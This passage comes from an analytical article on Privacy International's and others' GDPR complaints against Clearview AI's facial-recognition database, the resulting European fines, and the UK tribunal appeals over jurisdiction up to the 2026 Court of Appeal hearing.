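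The complaints also covered transparency and purpose. Clearview did not tell people that it had copied their pictures, so most had no reason to ask for a copy or object. It also took pictures that people had shared for social or professional reasons and used them for police searches. Police forces that used the service would also have to meet separate European rules on law enforcement, which allow them to use biometric data only where strictly necessary.

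In Privacy International's press release, Kouvakas said European law was very clear about the purposes for which companies can use people's data, and that extracting facial features or sharing them with police and companies "goes far beyond what we could ever expect as online users". His colleague Lucie Audibert, also a Legal Officer, said Clearview wrongly treated the internet as a public forum "where everything is up for grabs". Kouvakas was due to discuss the case again in his PrivSec Global talk that September.

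The rule against reusing data for a new purpose is less clear than Kouvakas suggested. It is easiest to apply to the organisation that first collected the data, such as a social network. Clearview could say that it collected the pictures itself and only ever had one purpose. His point about expectations is stronger, because what people can reasonably expect helps determine whether a company may rely on legitimate interests. The French regulator reasoned similarly in 2022, when it found that people who put photographs online do not reasonably expect a company to use them for police facial recognition.

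Clearview replied that it had never had a contract with an EU customer and did not offer its service in the EU. But between June 2019 and March 2020 a small number of British clients ran 721 searches in trials of the service, and Britain was an EU member for most of that period. Clearview's reply may still have been literally true, since these were only trials. The complaints mainly concerned the people in Europe who were in Clearview's database, regardless of where its customers were.

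### What the regulators decided

| Country | Complaint by | Decision | Fine | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Hermes Center | February 2022 | €20 million | Delete data on people in Italy, stop collecting it and appoint an EU representative |
| UK | PI | May 2022 | £7,552,800 | Delete data on UK residents and stop collecting it |
| Greece | Homo Digitalis | July 2022 | €20 million | Delete data on people in Greece and stop collecting it |
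| France | PI | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 | Delete data on people in France and stop collecting it without a legal basis |
| Austria | noyb | May 2023 | None | Delete the complainant's data and appoint an EU representative |

The ICO's findings broadly matched the complaints. It found that Clearview had broken the rules on legal basis, biometric data, telling people how their data was used, and letting them see it, delete it or object to its use. PI cannot take all the credit, because the ICO had opened an investigation with the Australian regulator in July 2020, ten months before PI complained.

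The fines in France, Italy and Greece total €65.2 million. Privacy International said in *Tribunal Confirms Clearview AI Bound by GDPR*, published after the British ruling of October 2025, that it understood that Clearview had paid none of them. The ICO cannot collect the British fine until the appeals are over.

Clearview does not appear to have obeyed the orders either. France imposed the additional €5.2 million because the company had not shown that it was complying. The Dutch regulator, which was not part of the 2021 complaints, fined Clearview another €30.5 million in 2024. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. Regulators have little leverage over Clearview because it has no European office and can keep selling searches elsewhere without paying the fines.

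### The British appeal

In June 2022 Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to ICO decisions. Clearview denied breaking the law and argued that the ICO had no jurisdiction over it. The tribunal considered jurisdiction first and ruled for Clearview on 17 October 2023, nearly a year after the hearing.

The dispute concerns two limits that the GDPR and the UK GDPR share. Territorial scope determines which organisations abroad the law applies to. The UK GDPR applies to a company with no British office if, for example, its use of personal data is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. Material scope determines which activities the law covers. The GDPR excludes any activity "which falls outside the scope of Union law", and Britain kept that exclusion after leaving the EU.

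The First-tier Tribunal held that Clearview came within the territorial scope, because its clients used its searches to monitor people, but fell outside the material scope. It accepted Clearview's evidence that all its clients worked in law enforcement or national security, in countries including the United States, Brazil, Mexico and Panama, and that none were now in the UK or the EU. The ICO could not regulate foreign governments, and the tribunal concluded, with little explanation, that it could not regulate their supplier either.

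In January 2025, the ICO received permission to appeal to the Upper Tribunal. Clearview's general counsel had called the appeal "meritless", according to Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope*.

### PI's intervention

PI applied to intervene on 25 April 2025, and a judge gave permission on 16 May. By then the appeal covered territorial as well as material scope. The judge thought PI's experience in this area would add to the ICO's expertise without repeating it. He limited PI to 25 pages of written argument and about 30 minutes at the hearing, which took place from 9 to 11 June.

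The barristers Marie Demetriou and Aarushi Sahore, instructed by the law firm AWO, argued PI's case. When PI announced the result, it quoted Audibert, who had since become a solicitor at AWO. PI's spokesperson was now Tom West, a programme director. Kouvakas does not appear in the tribunal's list of representatives or in PI's announcement. He may have worked on the intervention, since he helps coordinate PI's litigation, but his documented involvement in the challenge to Clearview dates from 2021.

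The Upper Tribunal ruled for the ICO on 6 October 2025 and published its decision the next day.

### Does Clearview monitor people?

Clearview argued that monitoring means actively watching people, or at least analysing what they do. It said that its computers only collected pictures and sorted them by facial features, and that nobody at the company looked at them. If the police used the results to monitor someone, it argued, the law applied only to the police, because they were the ones monitoring. Clearview's barrister, Anya Proops, also argued for a narrow reading because the provision applies to companies in other countries, which courts are normally reluctant to regulate.

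The ICO replied that a machine can monitor people without anyone looking. Its barrister, Jamie Susskind, gave the example of a hotel with a security camera in its lobby, which is monitoring its guests even if nobody ever plays the recording. He said Clearview's crawlers also build up a record of a person over time. The evidence included stored pictures of one man smoking, performing music, holding a large quantity of dollar bills, carrying a handgun, and appearing with the same child on different occasions. There were also police mugshots. Clearview had all of this ready before any client needed to search for him.

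The Upper Tribunal accepted the comparison with the hotel and held that Clearview itself monitors behaviour. It said monitoring can include automatically collecting, sorting and storing data so that someone can later use it to profile a person. It also held that the law would apply to Clearview even if only its clients did the monitoring, because its work was so closely connected with theirs.

The second finding looks safer on appeal. Clearview builds its database only so that clients can search it, so the connection is hard to deny, and Proops conceded that Clearview would be in "grave difficulty" on an ordinary reading of the words. It is more debatable whether Clearview itself monitors anyone. In an earlier case, *Soriano*, the Court of Appeal said that merely collecting information about someone's behaviour might not count as monitoring. The First-tier Tribunal had also thought that turning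 faces into numbers reveals nothing about what people do. Clearview also differs from a hotel camera, which records guests directly, because it copies pictures that other people took and published.

The Upper Tribunal answered that Clearview does much more than collect pictures, because it also organises them by person. Someone who wanted to follow a person's behaviour would need them organised this way. The tribunal also required the data to be gathered with later profiling in mind, which probably excludes an ordinary archive of web pages from its definition.

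### Does working for foreign police exempt Clearview?

Everyone agreed that the ICO cannot regulate foreign governments. Clearview wanted the same protection for a company that serves them. Proops argued that when a police officer uploads a photograph, the officer's work and Clearview's become "two sides of the same coin". On this argument, an order against Clearview would change the tool the officer uses, and so indirectly regulate a foreign state.

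PI and the ICO answered that Clearview was a private company selling a commercial service. International law can protect a company that acts as a state's agent or exercises a state's authority, but Clearview did not claim to do either.

PI and the ICO disagreed, however, about what the exclusion covered. The ICO thought "outside the scope of Union law" covered everything the EU had no power to regulate, including the activities of foreign states. Demetriou argued for PI that the phrase dealt only with the division of powers between the EU and its member states, which have kept control of matters such as national security. In PI's view, foreign states did not need the exclusion because international law already protected them.

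The tribunal preferred PI's reading. Both Proops and Demetriou had compared EU law to the rules of a members' club, and the judges thought it would be strange for such rules to deal with non-members. Clearview could therefore no longer rely on the wording its argument depended on.

PI's intervention therefore clearly affected the tribunal's reasoning, but probably not the result. PI's barrister and the ICO's described their readings as "different paths up the same mountain", and the tribunal said it would have ruled against Clearview under either one. Audibert's description of the intervention as "influential on the outcome" slightly overstates its effect.

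Clearview's two main arguments were also hard to reconcile. On territorial scope, it stressed its independence from its clients so that their monitoring would not count against it, but on material scope it said its work and theirs were inseparable. The judges found that Clearview and its clients did separate jobs, one after the other. The client uploads a picture, and Clearview then searches for matches.

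The ICO also objected that if British police used Clearview, the separate rules on law enforcement would bind the police, but on Clearview's argument no data protection law would bind Clearview. The tribunal did not need to rule on this. West, for PI, similarly said it would be a "massive problem" if police and intelligence agencies could outsource intrusive work to companies outside the law.

### The Court of Appeal

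The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law. Before the First-tier Tribunal could do so, the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal on jurisdiction, as the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) records in a December update. The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026, with PI again intervening through Demetriou, Sahore and AWO.

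*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the appeal, drawing on PI's 18-page written argument. Clearview denies that it monitors behaviour and that its clients' monitoring brings it within the law. It also says that it is exempt in any case because it serves foreign states. PI addressed only the exemption in detail and supported the ICO on the other points.

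According to PI, the court would have to dismiss the appeal if it found that Clearview itself monitors people, because Clearview does not claim an exemption for its own monitoring. PI's argument about foreign states would therefore matter only if the court decided that Clearview does not monitor people itself but is still covered by the law because its clients do.

Clearview also told the court that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). This claim has some basis, because Clearview would struggle to find every picture of a UK resident. After a legal settlement in Illinois in 2022, it blocked pictures that it could trace to the state through location data, server addresses and words such as "Chicago" in web addresses, but it estimated that only about 2% of its pictures carried location data. The Upper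 Tribunal had already held that a tribunal should address such concerns about proportionality later, when it considers the fine and the order themselves.

The Court of Appeal had apparently not given judgment by early December 2026. If Clearview wins, the fine and the order will no longer apply. If it loses, the First-tier Tribunal will still have to decide whether the company broke the law, more than four years after the ICO said it had.
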